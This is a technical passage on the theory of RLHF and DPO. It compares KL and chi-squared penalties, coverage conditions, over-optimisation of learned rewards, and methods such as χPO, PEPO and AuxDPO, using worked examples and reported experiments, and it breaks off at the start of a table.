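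KL-ball coverage is weaker than all-policy coverage, but often only slightly. If learned rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the argument above allows a divergence of 10 nats. A policy can stay within 10 nats while writing a one-in-a-billion response half the time, which multiplies that response's probability by 500 million. All-policy coverage would raise this factor only to a billion. The assumption is therefore much stronger than RLHF requires, since the RLHF policy cannot multiply any response's probability by more than exp(1/β), or about 22,000.

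Song and colleagues used the same idea to repair DPO. Their hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs, but at each step it also samples responses from the current policy and uses them to penalise that policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. HyPO needs neither labels for these responses nor a reward model. In 2024 they tested it on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, using two small Pythia models and GPT-4 as the judge.

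| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, which Song and colleagues took as a sign that coverage may not explain all of online RLHF's advantage. They suggested that a separate reward model might also generalise better. Even HyPO's divergences are large. At 27 nats, a policy could always write a single response that has a probability of about one in 500 billion under the reference policy.

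### A penalty that grows with the ratio

Huang and colleagues argue that the remedy is a different divergence. Their case rests on one inequality. Let e be the error in the reward of a response. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average of |e| under π ≤ √(C^π · average of e² under π_ref)

where C^π is the average of π/π_ref over responses from π. This coefficient equals 1 + 2D, where D is the chi-squared (χ²) divergence defined earlier. So the χ² divergence directly measures how much an error on the data can grow when the policy changes. KL divergence has no such link with the mean squared error.

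Suppose the reward model overrates one set of responses by 1 and is exact elsewhere. The mean squared error then equals the set's probability under the reference policy. The table shows the highest probability a policy can assign to the set when the KL divergence is limited to 1.

| Reference probability of the overrated set | Highest probability with KL = 1 | Highest probability with χ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
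| One in a thousand | 22% | 4.6% |
| One in a million | 9.5% | 0.14% |
| One in a billion | 5.9% | 0.0045% |

Cutting the mean squared error by a factor of a million reduces the damage by a factor of about 4 under the KL limit and about 1,000 under the χ² limit.

The algorithm, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log(π/π_ref), χPO uses

φ(π/π_ref), with φ(z) = z + log z

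χPO also clips the resulting reward differences to a fixed range. The term z comes from the χ² divergence and the logarithm from the KL divergence, so χPO penalises both. It includes the KL term because a χ² penalty alone can push the probability of a response to exactly zero, and the formula that recovers the reward from the policy then no longer holds. The logarithm prevents this, and the guarantee holds even if the logarithm has a very small weight.

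The mixed penalty limits increases in probability about as strictly as the χ² penalty alone. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the mixed penalty generates the excellent proof 0.9% of the time.

### The single-policy guarantee

Let v now be the mean squared error of the estimated reward differences on pairs from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues compare the average reward of χPO's policy with that of any target policy whose coefficient is C. Ignoring constants, they show that

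shortfall in average reward ≤ √(C·v) + β·C + v/β

The first two terms are the losses from misjudging the target and from penalising it, and the last is the loss from over-optimisation. If the learned policy has a large divergence D from the reference policy, it can be overrated by as much as √((1 + 2D)·v). Subtracting the penalty βD leaves at most √v + v/(2β), however large D is. A KL penalty does not offset the overrating in this way, because it can stay small while D becomes enormous.

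Choosing β = √(v/C) makes the total of order √(C·v). Since v shrinks as 1/n, χPO needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to come within ε of the target. Developers rarely know C, and without it the guarantee weakens to the order of C²/ε² comparisons. The bound also contains a factor exponential in the reward range, which comes from the Bradley–Terry model, and it holds only if the policy class contains the optimum under the mixed penalty.

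An example with four responses shows the difference from DPO. The data contain n comparisons of responses from the reference policy.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Common and bad | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

There is about a 13.5% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The labels then fit both reward functions equally well, so the learner may pick the wrong one. No method can reliably find the best response here, but a method can still try to match a policy that always gives the safe response, for which C is only 2.

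With n = 1,000, β = 0.032 and the wrong reward function, DPO gives the rare bad response 99.99% of the time, for an average reward near 0. χPO gives it 0.8% of the time and the safe response otherwise, for an average of 0.496. A stronger penalty raises DPO's average to at most about 0.47, near β = 0.145, because a strong penalty also makes DPO keep giving the common bad response. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that DPO fails at every β. In their setting, DPO amounts to fitting a reward and then optimising it with a KL penalty, so the result also applies to RLHF. It supports a conjecture by Song and colleagues that RLHF with a KL penalty cannot succeed under single-policy coverage alone.

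At this β, DPO lowers the probability of every response in the data and moves nearly all of it to a single response that is not in the data. This is extrapolation if the unseen response is good and over-optimisation if it is bad.

Huang and colleagues also compared the methods on TL;DR, using a Pythia model with one billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
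|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO does better when β is poorly chosen or training runs too long. But the same β imposes a much stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, so the lower rows partly compare a heavily penalized policy with a lightly penalized one.

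### Why circular preferences need more coverage

The guarantee requires each response to have its own reward. When preferences can be circular, Huang and colleagues instead aim for the minimax winner, the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. They prove that data covering this policy does not guarantee a small error. For every algorithm and any amount of data, there is a case where the expected error is at least 1/8, even though the minimax winner never gives a response more than twice its probability in the data.

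Suppose the data contain only responses A and B, equally often, and the two tie. A third response, C, never appears. If A beats C and C beats B, the best policy is always to answer A. If B beats C and C beats A, the best policy is always to answer B. The data cover the best policy well in both cases, but they are identical, so they can't be used to tell which policy is best. Under the Bradley–Terry model, neither case is possible, because a tie between A and B means that their rewards are equal, so C cannot beat one and lose to the other.

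An iterative version of χPO still has a guarantee for general preferences, but the guarantee requires broader coverage. For every policy, the data must cover some opponent that does nearly as well against that policy as any other opponent does.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In the examples so far, reward errors are modest, and the trained policy does harm by making an overrated response common. With the heavy-tailed errors mentioned earlier, a policy can reach very high scores while almost never departing from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

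The learned score is U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every a > 0. Suppose U has a heavy tail and an average of 0 under the reference policy. For a threshold t, we can build a new policy as follows.

1. Raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, keeping their proportions.
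2. Scale down all other responses to make room.

The policy then scores above t with probability c/t, so its average score is at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)). With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls to zero as t increases.

Suppose scores above t have probability 1/t² and c = 10. With t = 10,000, the new policy produces such responses once in a thousand attempts. Its average score is at least about 10, and its divergence is 0.01 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the divergence drops to 0.00015 nats. If the true quality V is light-tailed, its average cannot change much when the divergence is this small, even though the average score can rise without limit.

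For such a score, no regularised optimum exists at any β, because the divisor Z(x) is infinite. The theorem shows that useless policies with excellent scores exist, but which policy training produces depends on the algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow without limit, possibly with some gain in true quality. They expect worse results when developers hold the divergence to a fixed target.

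A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem. If the error X and the true quality V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. This result depends on independence. If only mediocre responses have any error, the highest scores go mostly to mediocre responses with large errors, even if the error averages zero at every level of quality.

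Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, give heavy-tailed scores. The larger model's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by only 0.02. Since these rewards appear light-tailed, they suggest that ordinary over-optimisation comes from dependence between error and quality.

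### A bound based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee that allows errors of any size on rare responses and does not require independence. They assume only that the learned and true rewards have a correlation of ρ > 0 under the reference policy. Write G for a policy's gain in true reward over the reference policy and G̃ for its gain in learned reward. Divide each gain by the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. Then

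G ≥ (1/ρ) · [G̃ − √((1 − ρ²) · 2D)]

where D is again the χ² divergence. If the right side is positive, the true reward has improved. The bound suggests maximising the learned reward minus a multiple of √D, with a smaller multiple when the correlation is high.

In the running example, suppose the reward model correctly gives excellent proofs a reward of 1 but also gives 1 to a set of flawed proofs that are just as rare. The correlation between the learned and true rewards is then 0.71. A policy that splits half its probability equally between the two sets has a true gain of 0.249 in average reward, and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.146. Another policy gives half its probability to the flawed proofs alone. Its learned reward is almost the same, but its χ² divergence is twice as large because it puts that probability on a smaller set. The bound guarantees no gain for this policy,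 and it has no true gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and χ² penalties by training a language model on a small reward model, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37, which fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty. At the best strength for each, the KL penalty gave 16.81 and the χ² penalty gave 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. The χ² penalty performed well over a wider range of strengths than the KL penalty, much as χPO did.

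### When the rare response is the good one

A χ² penalty protects against overrated rare responses by keeping all rare responses rare. In the four-response example, χPO gives the rare bad response only 0.8% of the time when the learner picks the wrong reward function, but it also gives the rare good response only 0.8% of the time when the learner happens to pick the right one. The pessimistic algorithm KL-PCB has the same drawback.

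For χPO, more data can reduce this drawback. Writing the excellent proof half the time requires a β of about 0.002, which the rule β = √(v/C), with C = 250, gives when v is about 0.001. A reward model that misses all excellent proofs has an error of 0.002. So the guarantee allows a penalty weak enough for the policy to favour the proof at roughly the point where there is enough data to tell that the proof is better.

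The χ² penalty works only if the reference policy also produced the data. It treats a response as uncertain when the reference policy seldom writes it, even if the response is common in the dataset. Developers often train small models on comparisons of responses written by larger ones, so this condition often fails. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem in an example with three responses whose rewards are noisy.

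| Response | Average reward | Probability in the data | Probability under the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4% | 0.025% |
| Second | 1.5 | 93% | 0.025% |
| Third | 1 | 3% | 99.95% |

The second response is the best and appears in nearly every comparison, yet χPO rejected it. Barla and colleagues explain that χPO treats the high estimate for this response as unreliable because the reference policy rarely gives it. DPO also failed, but because the data contain little information about the other two responses and it can overrate them. When the reference policy matched the data, χPO worked well and DPO did worse.

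χPO fails partly because of the penalty strength used in the experiment, β = 0.001. Even if the average rewards were known exactly, the optimal policy under the mixed penalty would give the second response only about 12% of the time, while the optimal policy under the KL penalty would give it almost always. More comparisons could not fix this without a smaller β. A companion experiment used a χ² penalty without a KL penalty, at a strength of 40, where even the true rewards would barely change the reference policy. The experiments show that the χ² penalty can reject a well-tested response, but not how well it would work at a well-chosen strength.

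The alternative that Barla and colleagues propose, PEPO, measures uncertainty by disagreement.

1. Split the comparisons into L separate subsets.
2. Train a slightly cautious version of DPO on each subset. The resulting policies share one frozen model and differ only in small added sets of weights.
3. Put the implicit rewards of the L policies on a common scale, and give each response the lowest of its L rewards.
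4. Sample from the policy that is optimal for these lowest rewards under the KL penalty.

In the three-response experiment, the policies agreed on the second response because it appeared many times in each one's training data, and PEPO chose it once the dataset was large enough. For a finite set of prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs only single-policy coverage, measured against the policy that produced the data, which need not be known. But the required number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so the bound is not useful in practice for text. The theorem also requires 59 policies for a single prompt with 1,000 possible responses and a 5% failure rate, whereas two or three were enough in the experiments with language models.

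Those experiments used UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. The figures are win rates against the starting model, each measured at the point in training where the method did best.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with added supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

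Plain DPO improved for the first few passes over the data and then declined sharply. The version with the lowest validation loss was not the best one, so developers could not rely on the loss alone to avoid the decline.

PEPO helps with a good response that is rare under the reference policy only if the response is common in the data. In the running example, 1,000 comparisons contain two excellent proofs on average. If the comparisons are split into three subsets, at least one subset contains neither proof. That subset provides no direct evidence that excellent proofs are better. If the policy trained on it leaves their odds unchanged, taking the lowest of the three rewards keeps those odds at about one in a thousand. With 12,000 comparisons, each subset would contain about eight excellent proofs, and the three policies could begin to agree.

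## How shared features let a policy go beyond its data

Cautious methods such as PEPO avoid a response until the comparisons provide direct evidence for it, which can be stricter than necessary. A reward model can generalise to unfamiliar responses if the reward depends on features they share with familiar ones, much as a reader can judge an unfamiliar proof by qualities seen in other proofs.

### An unseen response made of familiar parts

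Suppose the reward for a response y is a weighted sum of its features, w·φ(y), where φ(y) is a vector of numbers describing the response. For example, a proof's reward might be 1 for using a certain lemma plus 1 for treating the special cases. Most proofs do at most one of these, and the annotators never see a proof that does both.

| Proof | Features | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability at β = 0.1 |
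|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (0, 0) | 0 | 33.3% | below 0.001% |
| Lemma only | (1, 0) | 1 | 33.3% | 1.5% |
| Special cases only | (0, 1) | 1 | 33.3% | 1.5% |
| Both | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.1% | 97% |

The rewards of the lemma proof and the plain proof differ by exactly w₁, so comparisons between them determine w₁. A win rate of 73% for the lemma proof gives w₁ = 1. Comparisons between the special-cases proof and the plain proof give w₂ = 1 in the same way. The combined proof's reward must then be w₁ + w₂ = 2 higher than the plain proof's, although nobody has compared the combined proof with any other.

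The errors in the two weights add up in the unseen response. With 1,000 comparisons of each kind, each estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.07. The errors are independent, so their sum has a standard error of 0.07 · √2, or about 0.10. If both weights come out one standard error too low, the policy at β = 0.1 still produces the combined proof 94% of the time. With 20 such features, the standard error of the sum would be 0.32, and an error of that size would change the combined proof's odds against the plain one by a factor of 24. Errors with a common cause, such as annotators who undervalue every kind of rigour, grow faster with the number of features because they do not cancel.

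The choice of which responses annotators compare also matters. If they only compare the lemma proof with the special-cases proof, the votes split evenly and show that w₁ = w₂. But both weights could be 1, which would make the combined proof the best of the four, or both could be −1, which would make it the worst.

### One interaction that the data never show

The prediction assumes that the two features contribute separately to the reward. Suppose the lemma is false in the special cases, so a proof with both features contradicts itself. We can represent this with a third feature, the product φ₁φ₂, which equals 1 for the combined proof and 0 for the other three. If its weight is −3, the combined proof gets a reward of 1 + 1 − 3 = −1.

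The three familiar proofs have the same rewards as before and win the same share of votes. A learner that assumes additive features therefore returns the same policy, which writes the self-contradictory combined proof 97% of the time. That policy's regularised score is −1.60, compared with 0.67 for the untrained reference policy. A million more comparisons of the familiar proofs would not reveal the mistake, but 11 votes between the combined proof and the plain one probably would, because the combined proof would lose 73% of them.

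A learner could account for the interaction by including the third feature in its reward class. It would then have no estimate of the combined proof's reward, and a pessimistic method would avoid that proof. Twenty features have 190 pairwise interactions, and the learner can estimate each one only if it appears in the data.

### Coverage of features and coverage of responses

The probability-ratio coefficient is infinite for the combined proof because the data give it a probability of zero. Feature coverage asks instead whether the data vary in the directions needed to predict its reward. For comparisons, let Σ be the average of

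(φ(y) − φ(y′)) (φ(y) − φ(y′))ᵀ

over the compared pairs. This is a covariance matrix of feature differences. To predict the reward difference between two responses whose features differ by v, the relevant quantity is vᵀΣ⁻¹v. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ is large in directions where the compared responses hardly differ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(error in the predicted difference)² ≤ vᵀΣ⁻¹v · (mean squared error on the compared pairs)

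If half the comparisons are between the lemma proof and the plain proof, and the other half are between the special-cases proof and the plain proof, Σ is half the identity matrix. The combined and plain proofs differ by v = (1, 1), so vᵀΣ⁻¹v = 4. The error for the unseen combined proof is therefore at most twice the root-mean-square error on the data. If the reward class also includes the interaction between the two features, Σ has no inverse and this bound no longer applies.

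Song and colleagues define feature coverage using single responses. They average φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ under the data policy μ to get a matrix Σ_μ, then require the average of φ(y)ᵀΣ_μ⁻¹φ(y) to be finite under every policy π. This definition works for numerical scores but can be too weak for comparisons. If the data contain only the lemma proof and the special-cases proof, Σ_μ is invertible and the combined proof has a coefficient of 4, yet the votes cannot determine its reward.

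Shared features can also change how the number of comparisons depends on rarity. Suppose the lemma and the treatment of special cases each occur independently in 3.2% of proofs, so that about one proof in a thousand has both. For pairs from the reference policy, the coefficient vᵀΣ⁻¹v is then about 33. It would be about 500 if excellent proofs instead had a single feature found in no other proof. If excellent proofs were one in a million, the two coefficients would be about 1,000 and 500,000. If p is the probability of an excellent proof, the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/√p when excellence combines two independent, equally common features, and as 1/p when it depends on a feature found only in excellent proofs.

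### An unseen optimum under DPO

Song and colleagues use this idea to explain how DPO can improve a model while lowering the probability of both responses in its training pairs. They consider a single prompt, a reward w·φ(y) with known features and unknown weights, and policies of the form π(y) ∝ exp(w_π·φ(y)). Let y* be the response with the highest reward. Their Proposition 6.1 says that there is a dataset, drawn from a distribution μ, with these properties:

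- μ(y*) = 0, so the best response never appears.
- The data have feature coverage in the sense of Σ_μ.
- DPO returns a policy with π_DPO(y*) > 0.
- π_DPO(y) ≤ π_ref(y) for every response y with μ(y) > 0.

The proof uses three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), each with probability one third under the reference policy. The data contain only the first two. The printed proof gives the reward weights as (10, 1), which would make the third response the worst, but the argument works with the weights reversed, giving rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10.

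The second response beats the first in 98.9% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 4.5. The features change by the same amount from the second response to the unseen third as from the first to the second, so the third must be better by another 4.5. With β = 1, the regularised optimum gives the third response 98.9% of the probability, the second 1.1% and the first 0.01%. The second response becomes much less likely despite winning nearly every comparison, because those same comparisons imply that the third is better still. Both covered responses lose probability at every β.

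The proposition shows only that such a dataset exists. It doesn't give a sample size, and its proof assumes that learning recovers the reward differences exactly. The condition π_DPO(y*) > 0 is also weak, since every policy in this class gives every response some probability. In the three-response example, y* gains all the probability the other two lose because it is the only remaining response. With several unseen responses, a worse one could gain most of that probability without contradicting the proposition. Song and colleagues add that if the data contain a response with almost the same features as y*, a small estimation error could lead DPO to favour that response instead, though the policy would still be nearly optimal.

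An experiment tested the mechanism with 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 features. The learner received 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. These 50 did not include the best response, but their features spanned all 16 dimensions. Under both DPO and online RLHF, the best response became more likely, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely on average.

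A second simulation used 500 responses with no shared features, and the data covered half of them. DPO again raised the average probability of the unseen responses, but this time nothing in the data indicated whether they were good.

### Why another theorem finds no signal

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their Theorem 4.1 says that if a high-reward response y_h never appears in the comparisons for a prompt x, then a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves its probability unchanged:

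π_{t+1}(y_h | x) = π_t(y_h | x)

They infer that DPO cannot promote good behaviour that the data do not cover. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the same result in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. The two papers share two authors.

The proofs assume that training can adjust the log-ratio log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] of each response separately, as if the policy were a lookup table with one entry per response. If a response is absent from the data, the gradient with respect to its log-ratio is zero, so training leaves it unchanged. In a neural network, responses share weights, so changing the weights to raise the log-ratio of one response also changes the log-ratios of others.

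In the linear policy class, the effect is easy to calculate. A DPO step on a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ moves the policy's weights by c · (φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻)) for some c > 0. The score of any other response y, before normalisation, therefore changes by

c · φ(y)·(φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻))

When the lemma proof beats the plain one, the scores of the lemma proof and the unseen combined proof both rise by c. When the special-cases proof beats the plain one, the combined proof's score rises again, so its total increase is twice that of either the lemma proof or the special-cases proof. If every response has its own private feature, as in the theorem, the product above is zero for a response absent from the data.

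Even in a lookup table, the probability of a response absent from the data usually changes, because all the probabilities must sum to one. If three responses are equally likely and training raises the score of the first by 1 and lowers that of the second by 1, the third keeps its score but its probability falls from 33% to 24%. The DPO loss also leaves the total probability of absent responses undetermined, as in the earlier case of the uncovered response y₃. Kim, Bai and colleagues prove this in general. In a lookup table, absent responses can therefore gain or lose probability for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as the starting policy or the optimiser.

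Kim, Bai and colleagues demonstrated an effect of shared weights by training a language model for one step on a single comparison. The preferred response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed. But a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely. They remark that their theorem does not predict this increase, though one would expect it from the way language models represent meaning.

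### What the quality of the chosen responses changes

Pan and colleagues tested which response in a preference pair matters more, using a supervised fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A separate reward model ranked five responses to each prompt from best to worst. The team then trained the Llama model with DPO on pairs of responses from different ranks, using 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7%.

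| Chosen response | Rejected response | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 19.6% | 33.6% |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response changed it by at most 2.9. The pattern was weaker on other benchmarks, and on school mathematics, medium-quality chosen responses did slightly worse than low-quality ones. Pan and colleagues also kept the chosen responses fixed and widened the quality gap by substituting worse rejected ones, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

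They also fixed the chosen responses and drew the rejected ones from the model during training. They prove that when β is small, DPO in this setup is approximately supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with an added KL penalty. In the experiment on UltraFeedback, the two methods had similar win rates, 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for fine-tuning.

These results support collecting better responses, but they do not rule out that responses absent from the data can gain probability. AlpacaEval has its own prompts, so the training comparisons contain few if any of the answers it tests. The win rate still nearly tripled in the best case, whereas training would leave the model's answers to new prompts unchanged if Theorem 4.1 described a real language model.

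Pan and colleagues also argue that the chosen responses set a ceiling on quality. Their own formula for the DPO optimum is less restrictive. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from policies π_w and π_l, the optimum is

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π_w(y | x)/π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

When β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, this equals π_w, so the trained policy copies the chosen responses. A smaller β amplifies the difference between chosen and rejected responses. Suppose excellent proofs make up 1% of the rejected responses and 2% of the chosen ones. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes excellent proofs 92% of the time.

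### When preferred responses become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred response loses probability, as long as the rejected response loses proportionally more. Researchers call this drop in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement.

In the four-proof example, the drop in probability is harmless. The lemma proof is better than the plain one, but it falls from 33% to 1.5% because the policy moves to the combined proof, which is better still. If the interaction made the combined proof worthless instead, the training record would be the same, with the preferred responses losing just as much probability and the loss just as low. A developer can tell the two cases apart only by sampling from the trained policy and judging what it writes.

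Kim, Bai and colleagues point to a second cause. When they trained on a whole dataset at once, many preferred responses became less likely after a single step, although training on one pair alone had made its preferred response more likely. They attribute this partly to some responses having similar meanings. A step that makes a rejected response to one prompt less likely can do the same to a similar response that was preferred in a different comparison. This kind of displacement can happen even when the policy has not found a better response.

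### Transfer to new prompts

Feature coverage also matters for prompts that training never used. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study a policy trained on n prompts and ask how well it does on others. They assume a reward that is linear in known features, and policies of the matching exponential form. With high probability, the regularised shortfall on the whole population of prompts is at most of order

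1/√n, up to logarithmic factors

Here n is the number of prompts, and the learner receives the true reward of every response, so the result does not show how many comparisons are needed to learn the reward.

Li and colleagues' argument rests on algorithmic stability. A method is stable if replacing one training prompt changes the policy's score on any prompt only slightly, so a stable method cannot depend heavily on which prompts happened to be in its training set. They show that one replacement changes the score by at most order 1/√n under their feature-coverage condition. This condition splits each feature vector into a part within the directions found in the training prompts and a remainder outside them, and requires the remainder to shrink at least as fast as 1/n.

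This assumption fails if a valuable interaction never occurs in the training prompts. Its remainder then does not shrink, and the theorem does not apply. The bound contains no explicit factor for the number of features, but its constant grows when some covered direction varies very little. Li and colleagues also assume that the features of the possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent. The four proofs violate this, since (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their theory therefore covers transfer from one prompt to another, but not inference about an unseen response from other responses to the same prompt.

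The result extends to gradient ascent, where stopping after T steps adds an error of order T^(−1/4), so matching the 1/√n rate takes about n² steps. With stochastic gradients, the error is of order T^(−1/8), and matching the rate takes about n⁴ steps. Small simulations with 24 and 32 features agreed with the 1/√n rate.

### When the policy class cannot represent the reward

The favourable examples assume that the policy class can represent the optimal policy. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its policies can express only some reward functions through their log-ratios. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the true reward is not one of these, DPO chooses the expressible reward function whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often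 it occurs in the data. This choice can therefore depend on which pairs the developers collected, even with unlimited comparisons.

The example has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a reference policy that gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of the first response therefore always lowers the probability of the second, which has the highest reward.

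Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first wins 73% of them, and DPO fits this by making θ positive. This makes the best response less likely than before training and lowers the average reward below the reference policy's average of 1. If the comparisons are mostly between the first and second responses, θ becomes negative and the policy improves. If the other two kinds of pair are equally common, θ becomes positive once comparisons of the first and third outnumber each of them by more than about 3.6 to 1.

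Gopalan and colleagues prove their result for a strong penalty, where they can treat the policy class as approximately linear. In this example, the failure occurs at every β. With β = 0.1 and nearly all the data on the first and third responses, DPO almost always gives the first response and earns an average reward of about 1, although a different θ would earn nearly 2.

No coverage coefficient in this example exceeds 3, so good coverage does not prevent the failure. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO, which also requires the implicit reward to have a small error, because no θ makes that error small here. RLHF avoids the problem if its reward model can represent the true rewards, because it first learns that the second response is best and then searches for the best available θ.

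Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data, so the fitted rewards no longer have to match what the policy can express. A penalty keeps these numbers close to the directions that would not change the RLHF solution. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO.

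*Understanding the Performance Gap* compares the two methods more generally, again with unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| What the model classes can represent | Outcome |
|---|---|
| True reward and optimal policy | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| True reward only | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse |
| Optimal policy only | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF can do worse |
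| Neither | Either method can do better |

In the last case, the methods perform equally well if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* argues that the case in the second row is more common in practice than the one in the third, because an optimal policy is often more complicated than the reward that defines it.

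### Rewards with few active features

A reward model can outperform DPO even when both can represent the optimum. When only k of d feature weights are nonzero, a method that exploits this sparsity can lower the error from order d/n to order k·log(d/k)/n. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows that DPO can lose this benefit because a sparse reward may correspond to a policy with many nonzero weights.

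A language model writes one token at a time, so the optimal policy must choose each early token by accounting for everything the reference policy might write afterwards. Suppose a proof has two possible opening steps, β = 0.1, and an excellent proof has a reward of 1 while anything else has a reward of 0. The reference policy goes on to complete an excellent proof 1% of the time from the first opening and 0.1% of the time from the second. The value of an opening under the penalty is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/β) over its completions, which is 0.54 for the first and 0.31 for the second. A reward model only has to recognise an excellent proof once it is finished, whereas the policy must also encode how likely each opening is to lead to one.

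The formal construction uses responses of two tokens. The part of the reward that depends on the first token has k active weights out of d. The optimal policy's weights for that token also include the average over possible second tokens, which makes them dense. The results below assume the correct weights for the second token are given, and they ignore smaller logarithmic factors.

| Method | Estimation error |
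|---|---|
| Reward model limited to k nonzero weights | at most order k·log d/n |
| Reward model with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights | at most order √(k·log d/n) |
| DPO | at least order d/n |

The first method must search over sets of features, which is usually too slow. The second is practical but has a weaker guarantee. With d = 4,096 and k = 20, its upper bound is smaller than DPO's lower bound only up to about 100,000 comparisons, ignoring constants, so its advantage is proven only for small datasets. In experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit one as the data became scarcer.

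Again, we can't infer much about an unseen response from these average errors. In the four-proof example, the interaction feature is zero in every comparison. A penalty on the size of the weights sets that feature's weight to zero, because any other value would increase the penalty without improving the fit. The reward model then predicts a reward of 2 for the combined proof, whether the true reward is 2 or −1.

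## Collecting new comparisons during training

A fixed dataset cannot show whether the reward predicted for an unseen proof is accurate. Developers can check by sampling such proofs from the partly trained policy and asking annotators to compare them. Online preference learning repeats this step, so each new batch of comparisons uses responses from the current policy. Responses that were once rare may then appear often enough for annotators to compare them.

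### Several rounds with the one-in-a-thousand proof

In the excellent-proof example, p = 0.001, the reward advantage is 1 and β = 0.1. Each batch has 5,000 labeled comparisons, and both responses in each pair come from the current policy. All flawed proofs are equally bad, so only pairs with exactly one excellent proof provide information about the reward gap. The first batch contains about ten of these pairs. Suppose the excellent proofs win six of ten, slightly fewer than expected. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is then log(6/4), or 0.41. In later batches, the excellent proofs win the expected 73% of these pairs.

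| Batch | Excellent proofs in the policy that supplies the batch | Informative pairs | Excellent proofs in the updated policy |
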